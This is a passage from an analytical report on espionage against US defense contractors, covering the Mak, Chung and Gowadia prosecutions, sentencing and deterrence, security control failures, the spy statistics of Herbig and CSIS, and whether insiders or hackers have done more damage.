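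On appeal, Mak argued that the first instruction had relieved prosecutors of proving the second point. The closing argument gave this claim some support. In it, the prosecutor told jurors that, whatever the defense witnesses had said, the court had told them the Quiet Electric Drive paper was technical data. Carney had not gone that far, because a public paper could not be technical data. Smith agreed that the remark looked inaccurate out of context, but wrote that the argument was mainly about whether the witnesses were credible. The defense had been free to respond.

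Mak also pointed out that the government had certified the papers as technical data only after his arrest, one eight months later and the other eleven. He said this punished him for something that had not been a crime when he did it. Smith answered that the Munitions List describes categories because nobody could list every document, and that papers directly related to warships already fell into one of those categories. He also rejected a free-speech challenge, reasoning that the export rules restrict data because of its military use, regardless of the author's opinions, and that controls on weapons would achieve little if anyone could export the blueprints.

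Mak had raised several of these points for the first time on appeal, so he had to show a plain error that affected his rights. The judges called the evidence that he knew his actions were illegal "overwhelming." The ruling still leaves engineers to judge for themselves whether a paper falls into a controlled category, and they may get the official answer only after an arrest. Their main protection if they make an honest mistake is that prosecutors must prove willfulness.

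### How Boeing's papers qualified as trade secrets

To convict Chung of economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that each of six documents contained information that was actually secret, that Boeing had taken reasonable measures to protect it, and that its secrecy gave it economic value. Graber found few rulings on how to apply this test under the 1996 Act, so she turned to state trade secret cases.

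One fact in an otherwise public document can meet the secrecy test, as the number of elements in Boeing's antenna did. Courts disagree about whether a secret must be hard for everyone to find out or only for people in the industry. Graber didn't have to settle this, because Chung had not argued that anyone could easily work out the number.

For the second test, she cited cases in which courts accepted guards, locked rooms, labels or confidentiality agreements as reasonable measures. She also cited a case in which a company's job manuals failed the test because employees could take them home and nobody had told them the contents were secret. Boeing's engineers sometimes took papers home too, but they had signed confidentiality agreements and the company expected the papers back, so its ordinary plant security was enough.

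A stricter standard would be hard to apply. If the law protected only trade secrets that were impossible to steal, a company would lose protection whenever a thief succeeded. But because the standard is low, a conviction is poor evidence that the company had good security.

Boeing engineer Emad Farag gave the main evidence on economic value. He testified that the number of elements would reveal that the antenna could work on the shuttle without an active cooling system, which would help a competitor bidding to supply an antenna. From the lists of tasks and hours, a rival could also learn how Boeing solved problems and which tasks it did least efficiently, and therefore where to bid low.

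The trial court mistakenly admitted a State Department certificate that the documents contained export-controlled data, even though Chung could not cross-examine the official behind it. Graber held that the mistake was harmless because prosecutors did not have to prove that a trade secret was subject to export controls. The same mistake would have been more serious in Mak's case.

The foreign-agent charge rested on weaker evidence. Intent to benefit China was enough for economic espionage, but for this charge prosecutors also had to show that a Chinese official was still directing Chung after February 2003, a date nearly 15 years after Gu's last known request. Graber relied partly on the weeks Chung had spent indexing shuttle specifications, a task so tedious that a judge could infer someone in China had wanted it done.

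Chung's trial was the first on a charge of economic espionage. Some accounts call it the first case under the 1996 Act, but Graber cited earlier trade secret rulings under the Act, and two California engineers, Fei Ye and Ming Zhong, had pleaded guilty to economic espionage in 2006. Chung was tried without a jury, and the first jury conviction for economic espionage came in 2014, against Walter Liew, a businessman who had sold DuPont's process for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies. A jury has since convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of the same crime.

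### Can unclassified papers be national defense information?

Chung also disputed which federal sentencing guideline applied to him. The guidelines assign most crimes a numbered offense level, but they had none for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so Carney had to pick the guideline for the most similar crime. Chung wanted the one for economic crimes, which started at level 6 and rose with the victim's loss. Carney chose the one for gathering national defense information, which started at level 30, or 35 for Top Secret material.

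For someone with no criminal record, level 6 means at most six months in prison, while level 30 means about eight to ten years. A large loss could have closed much of that gap, but Carney concluded that nobody could accurately measure the financial loss caused by a foreign agent.

Graber upheld his choice. She reasoned that the guideline separates Top Secret information from everything else, so it does not require the rest to be classified. She also thought that information could concern national defense whether a contractor or the government held it.

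*Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a petition by Chung's lawyer on appeal, John Cline, asking the court to reconsider. Cline wrote that no reported decision had applied the term "national defense information" in this guideline to unclassified material that a private organization had produced and kept. Because the Espionage Act uses similar language, he warned, prosecutors might start using the Act against people who mishandled a company's unclassified papers. He also said the record contained no evidence that Chung had transmitted any secret material to China. The court denied the petition in December 2011.

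Cline's concern was reasonable, but Graber applied the guideline only by analogy, to set the punishment for a different crime. She did not hold that Chung's papers would support an Espionage Act conviction. When Long, Sun and Gong later took unclassified military data, prosecutors still relied on export and trade secret laws.

### Why Gowadia faced both kinds of charge

Neither law covered everything Gowadia sold. He said the government had never owned the missile nozzle because he invented it after his access to classified programs ended. The export charges largely avoided that dispute, because the license rule for defense services applies whether or not the information is classified. The Espionage Act covered the B-2's lock-on range more easily because the Air Force treated it as classified.

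The two laws also gave Gowadia different defenses. On the espionage charges, he could not contest the classification decisions, but Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled before trial that he could argue the material did not relate to national defense. Gowadia testified that he had made up his lock-on figures to market himself. The jury still convicted him on every B-2 count. A good guess by one of the bomber's designers could be nearly as useful to an enemy as the measured figure.

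On the export charges, Gowadia could argue that the information was public. McKeown compared the jury instructions in his case with those in Mak's and found Gowadia's arguably clearer, because the trial judge had listed the public-domain question among the elements that prosecutors had to prove. Gowadia, who was convicted partly over sales letters, also complained about the handling of an exception for "basic marketing information," but the judge had told the jury about that exception too.

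Gowadia's sentence was much longer because prosecutors used both laws. He got 32 years on each of the two counts of passing national defense information to China, 20 years on each of the four main export counts, and 10 years on each count of disclosing B-2 secrets to the potential customers. The terms ran concurrently, for a total of 32 years. Without the two China espionage convictions, concurrent terms would have totaled 20 years.

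### Did the long sentences deter anyone?

Mak received 293 months in prison, Chung 188 and Gowadia 384, while Su received only 46 for his part in a much broader theft. The later insider cases suggest that this gap had more to do with whether defendants went to trial or pleaded guilty than with whether they were insiders or stole over a network.

| Defendant | Route | How the case ended | Months in prison |
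|---|---|---|---|
| Gowadia | Insider | Trial | 384 |
| Mak | Insider | Trial | 293 |
| Chung | Insider | Trial | 188 |
| Williams | Insider | Guilty plea | 87 |
| Su | Network | Guilty plea | 46 |
| Gong | Insider | Guilty plea | 46 |
| Sun | Insider | Guilty plea | 38 |
| Long | Insider | Guilty plea | About 30 |

Gong received the same sentence as Su, who had pleaded guilty to one count with a five-year maximum. Mak and Chung each received more than the maximum for any one of their crimes, so Judge Carney, who presided over both their cases, must have ordered some terms to run one after another. The cases also differed in ways that the table leaves out, such as how long each man had worked with a foreign state, so a guilty plea explains only part of the difference in sentences.

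Prison can stop a particular person from stealing again. When the Justice Department announced Gowadia's sentence, an official said Gowadia would be "incapable of betraying the United States of America again." It is harder to tell whether his punishment discouraged anyone else. Long, Sun, Gong and Williams all took data after the three long sentences, but nobody can count the employees who considered a theft and decided against it.

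Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. An engineer who expects 24 years in prison if caught, but thinks the chance of that is 1 in 50, faces an expected punishment of less than six months. With a four-year sentence and a 1 in 4 chance of being caught, it would be a year. Mak and Chung had each dealt with Chinese officials for years without being arrested, so they could easily have thought the risk was small.

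Even a clear warning did not always deter people. Gowadia kept working for China after officers searched him at an airport. Chung still had hundreds of thousands of pages at home five months after the FBI interviewed him, although he was throwing some away. Such people are unusually hard to deter, so their cases don't show how an ordinary employee would react.

Foreign officials run much less risk. The United States never tried Gu or the two Chinese officers who worked with Su. A foreign government can keep its officers at home, where American police can't arrest them. An indictment rarely leads to prison for these officers, but it may still stop them from traveling and show companies the methods they used.

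Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, was a rare exception. He tried to obtain aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation, and Belgian police arrested him in 2018 after he traveled to Belgium to meet one of the company's employees. The United States extradited him, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. China got him back in a prisoner exchange two years later, which weakened the deterrent for his colleagues.

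### Wrongful prosecutions and the China Initiative

Some prosecutions have also harmed people who were not spies. In October 2014, agents arrested Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist in Ohio, and accused her of illegally downloading data about American dams and lying to investigators. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, shortly before her trial. The Commerce Department still fired her later, and she fought the department for years before it settled with her in 2022.

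In May 2015, agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, over emails to colleagues in China. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, saying he had shared the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater, which is used to make superconducting films. Experts, including one of the heater's inventors, explained that the emails showed a different device, and prosecutors dropped the case in September. The case depended on a technical claim that an independent expert could have checked before the arrest.

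Both cases predate the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to prioritize economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. Many of the initiative's best-known cases involved professors accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from American agencies, rather than of stealing secrets. Several of these prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022.

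Civil rights groups and many scientists said the program amounted to ethnic profiling, because it encouraged investigators to treat Chinese ancestry and ordinary academic contacts as suspicious. The department ended it in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its National Security Division, said he had found no sign that bias influenced prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said the threat from the Chinese government was real and that prosecutions would continue.

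Olsen's answer does not fully address the criticism, because prosecutors can treat every case they receive fairly even if agents were biased in choosing whom to investigate. Such bias could also make thefts harder to discover. Contractors rely on cleared employees to report foreign travel and contacts, and employees who fear that an innocent trip will lead to an arrest have a reason to report less.

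Chinese officials sometimes appealed to ancestry. In a 1987 letter, Gu praised Chung for serving "your country," although Chung had been an American citizen for 15 years. The letter was good evidence against Chung because it showed what an official had asked him to do. His ancestry alone would have been weak evidence, since he shared it with millions of people who had stolen nothing. Investigators who looked only for people of Chinese descent would also have missed Gowadia, who came from India, and Williams, an Australian who sold his employer's code to a Russian broker.

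## Which protections failed, and what exposed the thefts?

The contractors' own security staff don't seem to have exposed any of the four main thefts. The companies had security measures, some of them strict. Mak, Chung and Gowadia got past several, but others never covered the data they took. Most didn't apply to Su, who didn't work for any of the companies he helped steal from.

### Eight controls and four thefts

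In the table below, "failed" means a control covered the person or the data and the thief got past it. "Absent" means no rule required the control for that data, and there is no sign that the company used it anyway. "Not applicable" means the control could not have stopped the theft, for instance because the thief had already left the company.

| Control | Mak | Chung | Gowadia | Su |
|---|---|---|---|---|
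| Hiring and vetting | Failed: lied on his clearance forms | Not applicable: no known contact with China until later | Not applicable: no known disclosures until later | Not applicable |
| Reinvestigation | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable: clearance had ended | Not applicable |
| Reporting of foreign contacts | Unknown | Failed | Not applicable: duty had ended | Not applicable |
| Limits on access | Not applicable: his job required the papers | Failed: had papers from a rocket program he reportedly never worked on | Not applicable: his job had required the knowledge | Unknown |
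| Control of copies | Failed | Failed | Failed for papers, not applicable to know-how | Unknown |
| Monitoring | Absent | Absent | Not applicable: no longer an employee | Failed: intruders reportedly went unnoticed for three years |
| Departure procedures | Not applicable: still employed | Absent | Failed: kept classified papers | Not applicable |
| Network defense | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Failed |

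Some of these entries are judgment calls. The reporting rule failed whether Chung hid his dinners with Chinese consuls or reported them and nobody acted. It is less clear that vetting failed, because he received his clearance in 1973 and his earliest known letter to China dates from 1979.

Vetting may have missed far more about Mak than a false answer on a form. ClearanceJobs' *This Day in History Chi Mak Arrested for Passing U.S. Navy Secrets* (2021) repeats a belief that Chinese intelligence trained him and sent him to the United States to collect defense secrets. According to OC Weekly, prosecutor Gregory Staples thought Mak had been spying since the Vietnam War, when Mak worked in a Hong Kong tailor's shop that American naval officers used. The jury did not have to decide whether any of this was true.

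Trial evidence about security can also be slanted. Edward Appel, a former FBI counterintelligence executive, said that such trials "end up putting corporations and the government on trial" for weak controls over data. In Chung's case, prosecutors had to show that Boeing's security measures were reasonable, so they had good reason to present them favorably. Mak's lawyers had an interest in making Power Paragon's security look weak.

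### Broken rules and missing rules

Chung kept two Delta IV documents at home, although Boeing did not let employees take them out of the building. Boeing could have enforced this rule without a new law or contract by numbering the copies and counting them every month.

Enforcing the existing rules would have done less to protect the shuttle specifications, because Chung had a valid account and no rule required Boeing to watch for employees who printed unclassified drawings in bulk. Someone would first have had to decide that such files should be monitored and who would pay for it. Even the insider-threat rules adopted later require monitoring only on classified systems.

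Power Paragon had both problems. It forbade employees to take documents home, but engineers reportedly did so anyway, and better enforcement might have kept Mak's papers in the building. Mak made his last disks at his dining table on a Sunday, according to Lynch's *Law enforcement struggles to combat Chinese spying*, so the company's computers could not have recorded that copying. Even if Power Paragon had followed every rule for classified material, Mak could still have taken the papers on the final disk, because none of them was classified.

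Enforcement also depends on honest companies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, describes Acme Reporting, a cleared stenography firm in Washington. In the 1980s its staff tore up classified transcripts and left them in an alley dumpster, while the company lied to government auditors about its procedures. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger without a clearance, took a pile of pages home and, by his own account, gave more than 40 of them to the Soviets. The auditors then changed how they checked companies.

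Northrop could have recovered Gowadia's classified papers with a proper check when he left, but it had no control over the nozzle he designed 17 years later. Stopping that was up to customs officers and the FBI. Stopping Su required better network defenses, because even perfect vetting of employees would not have affected him.

### How each theft came to light

Prosecutors did not tell the jury what started the Mak investigation. The New York Sun's *FBI Frets in Spy Case Over China* cites a Washington Times report that someone in China's security apparatus had identified the family. This account fits the FBI's 2005 affidavit better than it fits the lead agent's later recollection that the tip did not name Mak. It would also explain the prosecutors' silence, since discussing the tip in court could have exposed the source. But the claim rests on a single newspaper report.

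Herbig dates the start of Mak's spying to 1983, 22 years before his arrest. That year also appears in the confession that Mak denied making, and most of the evidence that convicted him comes from 2004 and 2005.

The Mak case then exposed Chung, whose details were in Mak's address books. Judge Carney wrote in the U.S. District Court's *U.S. v. Chung* (2009) that Chung had been a Chinese agent for over thirty years. Herbig counts from Chung's 1979 letter, which gives 27 years up to the search of his house. Counting from the first documented requests for aircraft technology, in 1985, gives 21. Boeing might never have learned of the theft without the Mak investigation. China Watch Canada's *How the F.B.I. Cracked a Chinese Spy Ring* (2014), a repost of a magazine article, calls it one of the FBI's biggest counterintelligence investigations.

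Gowadia's aggressive marketing exposed him, according to Kidwell. By then he had been disclosing secrets for about six years, counting from the course he taught abroad in 1999, or about three, counting from the fax to Switzerland, the earliest disclosure behind his convictions.

It is unclear what first led investigators to Su. The conspiracy had run for more than five years when Canadian police arrested him. The FBI had to compare one of the hackers' file listings with Boeing's systems to confirm where the listing came from. This suggests that the FBI already had the hackers' emails, but we don't know how it got them. An alarm at Boeing or another victim could still have started the case.

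Colleagues were well placed to notice Mak and Chung, but people seldom report each other. Herbig cites a 1994 national poll in which respondents split evenly on whether someone who saw a colleague break security rules should report the colleague at once or first advise them to stop. In later research, focus groups said they would report behavior with an obvious link to security, such as keeping classified material at home. By that standard, colleagues who saw Mak or Chung leave with unclassified papers might well have said nothing, especially when other engineers took work home too.

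### What Herbig found about 209 American spies

Herbig studied 209 Americans whose spying or attempted spying came to light between 1947 and 2015. Courts convicted most of them, but she also included people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to lesser crimes, if there was clear evidence of espionage. She relied mainly on press reports, books and other public sources.

| Began spying | People | Held a clearance at the start | Held no clearance | Volunteered | Spied for five years or more |
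|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 34 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 47 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 39 | 12 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 120 | 56 |

About two-thirds of the 138 held a clearance when they began spying, and the status of nine others is unknown. The group probably includes a few people who had already decided to spy when they applied. For instance, Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and then told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. He later received a Top Secret clearance at the State Department.

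People who seek a clearance in order to spy seem to be a minority of spies. An earlier Defense Department study, quoted in History News Network's *Changing Profile of Spies on America*, found that "very few people" apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) likewise concludes that trusted employees more commonly turn to spying later, when their circumstances change. But The Washington Times (2008) reported that three of nine recent spies with clearances had concealed part of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. Better vetting might have caught those three.

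Of the three engineers, only Chung clearly began spying while he held a clearance. An investigator in 1973 could not have found letters he had not yet written, so the government had to keep checking him afterward. Such checks often look for money trouble, and 68 of the 209 spies reportedly had debt problems. The checks might have flagged Gowadia if he had still been cleared, but probably not Mak or Chung, since neither seems to have spied for money.

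Volunteers outnumbered recruits by 120 to 87, with two people unclassified. *Treason 101*, a security training guide, reports that about 75 percent of cleared Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years had volunteered or joined a friend who had. Volunteers risk getting caught while looking for a buyer, because the FBI watches the embassies they are likely to approach. Recruits don't have to take that risk. Herbig lists Gowadia as a volunteer and Mak and Chung as recruits. Five people on her list with links to China, including Mak, his wife and Chung, were not arrested or exposed for at least 20 years. All five were recruits, but five cases are too few to show that recruits generally last longer before being caught.

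The study is a limited guide to technology theft. It covers only American citizens, which excludes Su and his partners, and just 30 of the people in it worked for government contractors. In 186 of the 209 cases, the offense was at least partly classic espionage, which usually means giving classified information to a foreign government. Only one case, evidently Chung's, counts as economic espionage.

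Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The share of spies without clearances rose from 18 percent in the first period to 43 percent in the last, partly because prosecutors used other laws more often and Herbig counted more of those cases. Long spying careers became less common, which she calls heartening, but someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the longest-running spies may still be undiscovered.

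Even the clearance figures are uncertain for two of the engineers. By Herbig's dates, Mak began spying two years before he became a citizen, when he ordinarily could not have held a clearance, and Gowadia began two years after his clearance ended. Neither is on her list of 62 spies without clearances, so she must have counted them as cleared or unknown.

### Do clearances work because so few holders spy?

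Defenders of the clearance system can reply that almost nobody who holds a clearance becomes a spy. The 138 cleared spies began spying over about 69 years, an average of two a year. If four million people hold clearances, that is one new spy a year for every two million holders.

That figure shows that known espionage is rare, which is a good reason not to treat every cleared engineer as a suspect. But clearances may not be why it's rare, because most people would never spy anyway. If vetting stopped half of all would-be spies, there would have been four a year without it instead of two, which is still only one in a million and would have looked almost as good.

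If another 200 million adults hold no clearance, the 62 uncleared spies came from a group 50 times as large as the cleared one. By the same arithmetic, a cleared person would seem about 110 times as likely to spy as an uncleared person. Any such difference would probably arise because cleared people have secrets to sell and foreign intelligence services look for people with access, not because of the clearance itself.

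The base rate also includes undiscovered spies among the millions of loyal clearance holders, as it would have included Chung until his clearance ended in 2002. It measures the number of spies rather than what was lost, so an engineer with 300,000 pages at home raises it no more than a sailor whom the FBI caught before he had sold anything.

A fairer test would compare thefts by cleared and uncleared engineers who handled the same unclassified drawings at the same companies. Herbig's study cannot provide that comparison because it includes only people who spied or tried to.

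## Did insiders or network intruders do more damage?

Herbig's study can't be used to compare insiders with network intruders, and any comparison depends on what counts as damage. Damage could mean the number of thefts, the amount of data taken, how sensitive it was, or how much it helped a foreign military. An engineer who reveals a single number, such as how close an air force can get to a bomber, may help a foreign military more than an intruder who copies a million files that nobody ever reads.

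### What the CSIS survey counts

The most useful public list comes from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. Its latest edition covers 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to February 2023. CSIS excluded spying on American firms in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits. Among the cases where CSIS could identify who was responsible and what they wanted, 46 percent involved hacking and 29 percent were aimed at military technology.

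CSIS calls hacking "China's preferred mode of espionage," but hacking makes up only 46 percent of the cases it counts. The other 54 percent include cases of agents who harassed Chinese dissidents, professors accused of hiding Chinese funding, and the spy balloon that crossed the country in 2023, so they were not all insider thefts. CSIS gives no separate hacking figure for military technology, so the 46 percent is not an estimate for defense contractors.

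Entries on the list cover very different amounts of spying. A February 2013 entry about a single Chinese military hacking unit covers 115 American victims, while Mak also has one entry, for disks that never left Los Angeles. Some events appear twice. A theft of Space Shuttle data from NASA networks has identical entries under April 2005 and April 2006, and Ji Chaoqun, who gathered information on engineers for Chinese intelligence, has separate entries for his accusation and his conviction. Counting victims instead of entries would give intruders a larger share, because one group of hackers can attack a hundred companies, while an employee usually steals from one employer at a time.

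The totals also depend on what the compilers decide to include. CSIS's earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), lists 152 incidents and attributes 30 percent of those with a known actor to private Chinese citizens. In the later, longer edition, their share is 41 percent. The increase may reflect a change in Chinese spying, but the later edition also includes many of the academics whom prosecutors charged during the China Initiative. A separate database described in The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) already held 274 cases, more than either edition, because it covered Chinese espionage worldwide.

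### Two kinds of evidence

Nobody knows whether insider theft or network intrusion is more underreported. The public usually learns about an insider from a prosecution, which requires a named suspect and enough evidence to charge him. An employee who moves to China before anyone checks his laptop may never face a US court. An intrusion can become public without any suspect if a security company or an unnamed official reports it. But many intrusions probably go unnoticed, and agencies keep some secret to avoid revealing how they found them.

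The standard of evidence varies even within the CSIS survey. The February 2012 entry in its main list states as fact that Chinese hackers stole classified information about the F-35, but an appendix attributes the claim to media reports.

The list's dates can also be misleading. Chung is listed under February 2008, when prosecutors charged him, although he sent the B-1 manuals to China in the 1980s. CSIS found that 69 percent of the incidents came to light after Xi Jinping took power, but some of that spying may have happened earlier. CSIS acknowledges that the rise in cases after 2009 may reflect greater publicity, and calls the list "more anecdotal than we would like."

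### What cleared companies report

DCSA's yearly reports on foreign targeting measure attempts, not thefts. Cleared companies report suspicious contacts, and the agency's analysts sort them by method. The 2025 edition, which DCSA (2026) released in January, describes a "significant shift" toward approaches to people and away from purely technical cyberattacks. Foreign intelligence services increasingly use résumés, job solicitations and requests to consult experts.

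This doesn't show that insiders now take more than hackers do, because a company can easily notice and report a résumé from abroad but can't report an intruder it hasn't found. Most of these approaches probably don't lead to theft, since an applicant has to get the job before he can take anything, and some applicants are presumably just looking for work.

According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, DCSA received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in one recent year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. The serious reports from that year alone far outnumber the publicly known cases. If 29 percent of all the incidents on CSIS's list were aimed at military technology, that would be about 65 incidents in 23 years.

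Counts of security violations are an unreliable measure of losses to espionage, because many violations may not involve a spy. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA documented more than 800 violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. Nearly 60 percent were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. In a data spill, classified information ends up on a computer that isn't authorized to hold it, which can happen when an employee attaches the wrong file to an email. Spills still matter for this comparison because they can put classified information on the ordinary networks that intruders reach most easily.

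### Pages and gigabytes

The largest public figure for stolen data is about 50 terabytes. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), an article in International Security, reports that Chinese hackers gained access to this much when they entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011. The Gillis' summary in The Washington Post, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), gives a similar total for data that China had reportedly stolen over 15 years. The figure is rough because the hackers may not have copied all the data they gained access to.

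Intruders took so much more data than insiders that even a large error in the estimates would not close the gap. If a scanned page takes up 100 kilobytes, Chung's 300,000 pages would come to about 30 gigabytes. The submarine files that hackers took in 2018 came to 614 gigabytes, and 50 terabytes is 50,000 gigabytes. Part of the difference is due to when Chung worked. A portable drive can now hold several terabytes, so an insider today could carry out far more than he did.

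The amount of data stolen doesn't show what it was worth. If Chung's pages had contained only text, at 2 kilobytes each, the same information would have fit into 0.6 gigabytes. Someone who copies an entire server also gets duplicates, old drafts and photographs, while valuable information such as the B-2's lock-on range takes up only a few bytes.

### Why a state might prefer hackers

Government hackers run little risk of arrest and can keep trying different companies. One successful break-in may also lead to others. CSIS describes how hackers broke into the security company RSA in 2011, stole information about the devices its customers used to log in, and used it in further attacks. In 2018, US officials disclosed that hackers had stolen from companies that manage other businesses' computers.

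An insider is harder to replace than access to a company's network. A foreign service may spend years finding and cultivating someone with the right job, and that person may expose others if caught, as Mak's address books exposed Chung. A hacking group that loses access to one company can usually keep attacking others.

### What insiders can offer

Insiders can reach classified information much more easily than network intruders can, because the government keeps it on computers separate from the internet. Gowadia gave away Top Secret information. Tai Shen Kuo, another agent on CSIS's list, gave China classified information he got from Gregg Bergersen, a weapons policy analyst at the Pentagon.

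An insider also knows which drawing is current and which test failed, so he can pick the few documents that matter and then explain them. Chung mailed answers to questions that Chinese engineers had asked him in Nanchang. Shapour Moinian, a former military pilot who worked for several defense contractors, traveled abroad to brief his contacts on his work and later pleaded guilty to acting as China's agent.

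*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) calls insiders the "most damaging vector" for Chinese economic espionage. This is compatible with CSIS's view that China prefers hacking, since the most common method isn't necessarily the most harmful.

But intruders have taken very sensitive material too. According to CSIS, hackers who broke into a naval weapons station at China Lake, California, in 2003 took data on stealth aircraft and on the design and testing of nuclear weapons. The 2018 submarine files were also highly sensitive when combined. The public record probably understates such losses, because the government can often keep a break-in secret, whereas an insider's trial forces it to disclose some of what he took.

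### When insiders and hackers worked together

Su Bin chose files for hackers to steal, although he worked for none of the companies. Prosecutors have also accused company employees of helping hackers. In October 2018 they announced charges against Chinese intelligence officers and hackers over a long campaign against aerospace companies. They allege that one employee at a French manufacturer's office in China put malicious software on a company computer, and that another, who managed the office's computer security, warned the officers when investigators discovered it.

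Stolen data can also help a foreign intelligence service identify people to recruit as insiders. In 2014, suspected Chinese hackers broke into companies that did background investigations for US security clearances. The wider theft that followed included clearance records, in which applicants must disclose their debts and relatives abroad. CSIS does not link the theft to any particular recruit, so this remains a risk without a documented case.

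### Can a state build what it steals?

A stolen design benefits a foreign military only if that military can use it. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are so complex that a state cannot copy them quickly, even with the blueprints. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million.

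They give two reasons. The first is that a state can use what it has stolen only if it has suitable factories, laboratories and trained staff, which they call absorptive capacity. The American spy John Walker and his ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made quiet propellers for its submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers.

The other reason is that much of the necessary know-how was never written down. When the United States tried to make more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, it found that few records of the process remained and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Reproducing the material took about ten years. Gilli and Gilli put the cost at more than $90 million in their article and $69 million in the newspaper summary.

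Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Imperial Germany matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship within three to five years, although its navy had at first ignored intelligence about the ship. China started work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. It could draw on stolen American files, foreign partners and the wreckage of an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia. The J-20 still took about 20 years to enter service, as long as the American F-22. They judge it inferior to the F-22, with weaker engines and a shape that is easier to detect. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015 and was still struggling with them in 2019.

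On this account, insiders have an advantage over network intruders because know-how passes most easily in person. Gowadia helped Chinese engineers test his nozzle and analyze the results, help they could not have gotten from stolen files. But no engineer understands a whole modern aircraft. More than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could explain at most one part of it.

Gilli and Gilli accept that theft can sometimes be decisive. In The Washington Post, they write that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. A country can also improve its industry or buy what it lacks. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union removed at least part of the obstacle in the propeller case by illegally acquiring more accurate milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company.

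### Objections to the argument

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China may trail the United States in stealth technology but is ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly, even though its scientific principles date from the 19th century. This slow spread supports their claim that copying is hard, but it doesn't show how much the theft helped China, because a fighter inferior to the F-22 can still threaten American tanker aircraft or the air forces of China's neighbors.

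Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz had earlier warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable."

A larger limitation is that the argument is only about copying. To find American submarines, a navy needs to know how much noise they make, which a stolen test report may show, but it doesn't need to be able to build one. Some of the most worrying losses in the contractor cases, including the B-2's lock-on range and the submarine sensor data, could help the recipient plan tactics long before its factories could match American ones.

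The article's evidence also stops in early 2019. China has since built large numbers of J-20s with domestic engines, and in 2024 it displayed another stealth fighter, the J-35. Stolen data may have contributed to this progress, but so may two decades of experience, which a country needs, according to the theory.

### Did theft shorten China's aircraft programs?

American officials have made strong claims about what China gained. Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency, feared that hacking could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history." In *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), an interview in Strategic Studies Quarterly, former deputy defense secretary Robert Work called industrial and technical espionage the first step in China's plan to overcome its technological inferiority. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from MITRE, a nonprofit that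 does research for the government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology.

None of these claims measures how much time theft saved. The strategy Work described may or may not have succeeded. Absorbing foreign technology includes buying it, and much of the help that Gilli and Gilli list was legal, such as a Russian license to build the Su-27 fighter. MITRE also says that the difficulty of copying advanced technology limits the strategy.

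CSIS reports that hackers stole from foreign companies between 2010 and 2015 to support the development of the C919, a Chinese airliner. The aircraft entered service in 2023 with engines from a Franco-American manufacturer. Theft may have helped with other parts, but it had not given China an engine it was ready to use.

Gilli and Gilli's own comparison can't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how long China would have needed to develop the J-20 without stolen data. The aircraft took 20 years, as long as the F-22. Theft saved seven years if China would otherwise have needed 27, and nothing if it would have needed 20 anyway.

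Their cost comparison is weaker still. They put China's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they cite ($100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) give a range of 16 to 30 percent. Neither range isolates the effect of theft, which would mostly reduce development costs rather than the cost of building each aircraft.

The best evidence would be Chinese engineering records. They might show that designers skipped a test because they had read the American results, or changed a part soon after a stolen drawing arrived. A copied mistake would also be persuasive, because two teams are unlikely to make the same unusual error independently. Without such evidence, analysts could compare programs that received stolen data with similar ones that did not. To attribute the damage to an insider or a hacker, they would also have to know how the designers got their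 copy, since China could have obtained the same drawing both ways. American intelligence agencies may hold some of this evidence, but publishing it could expose their sources.

### A judgment for each measure

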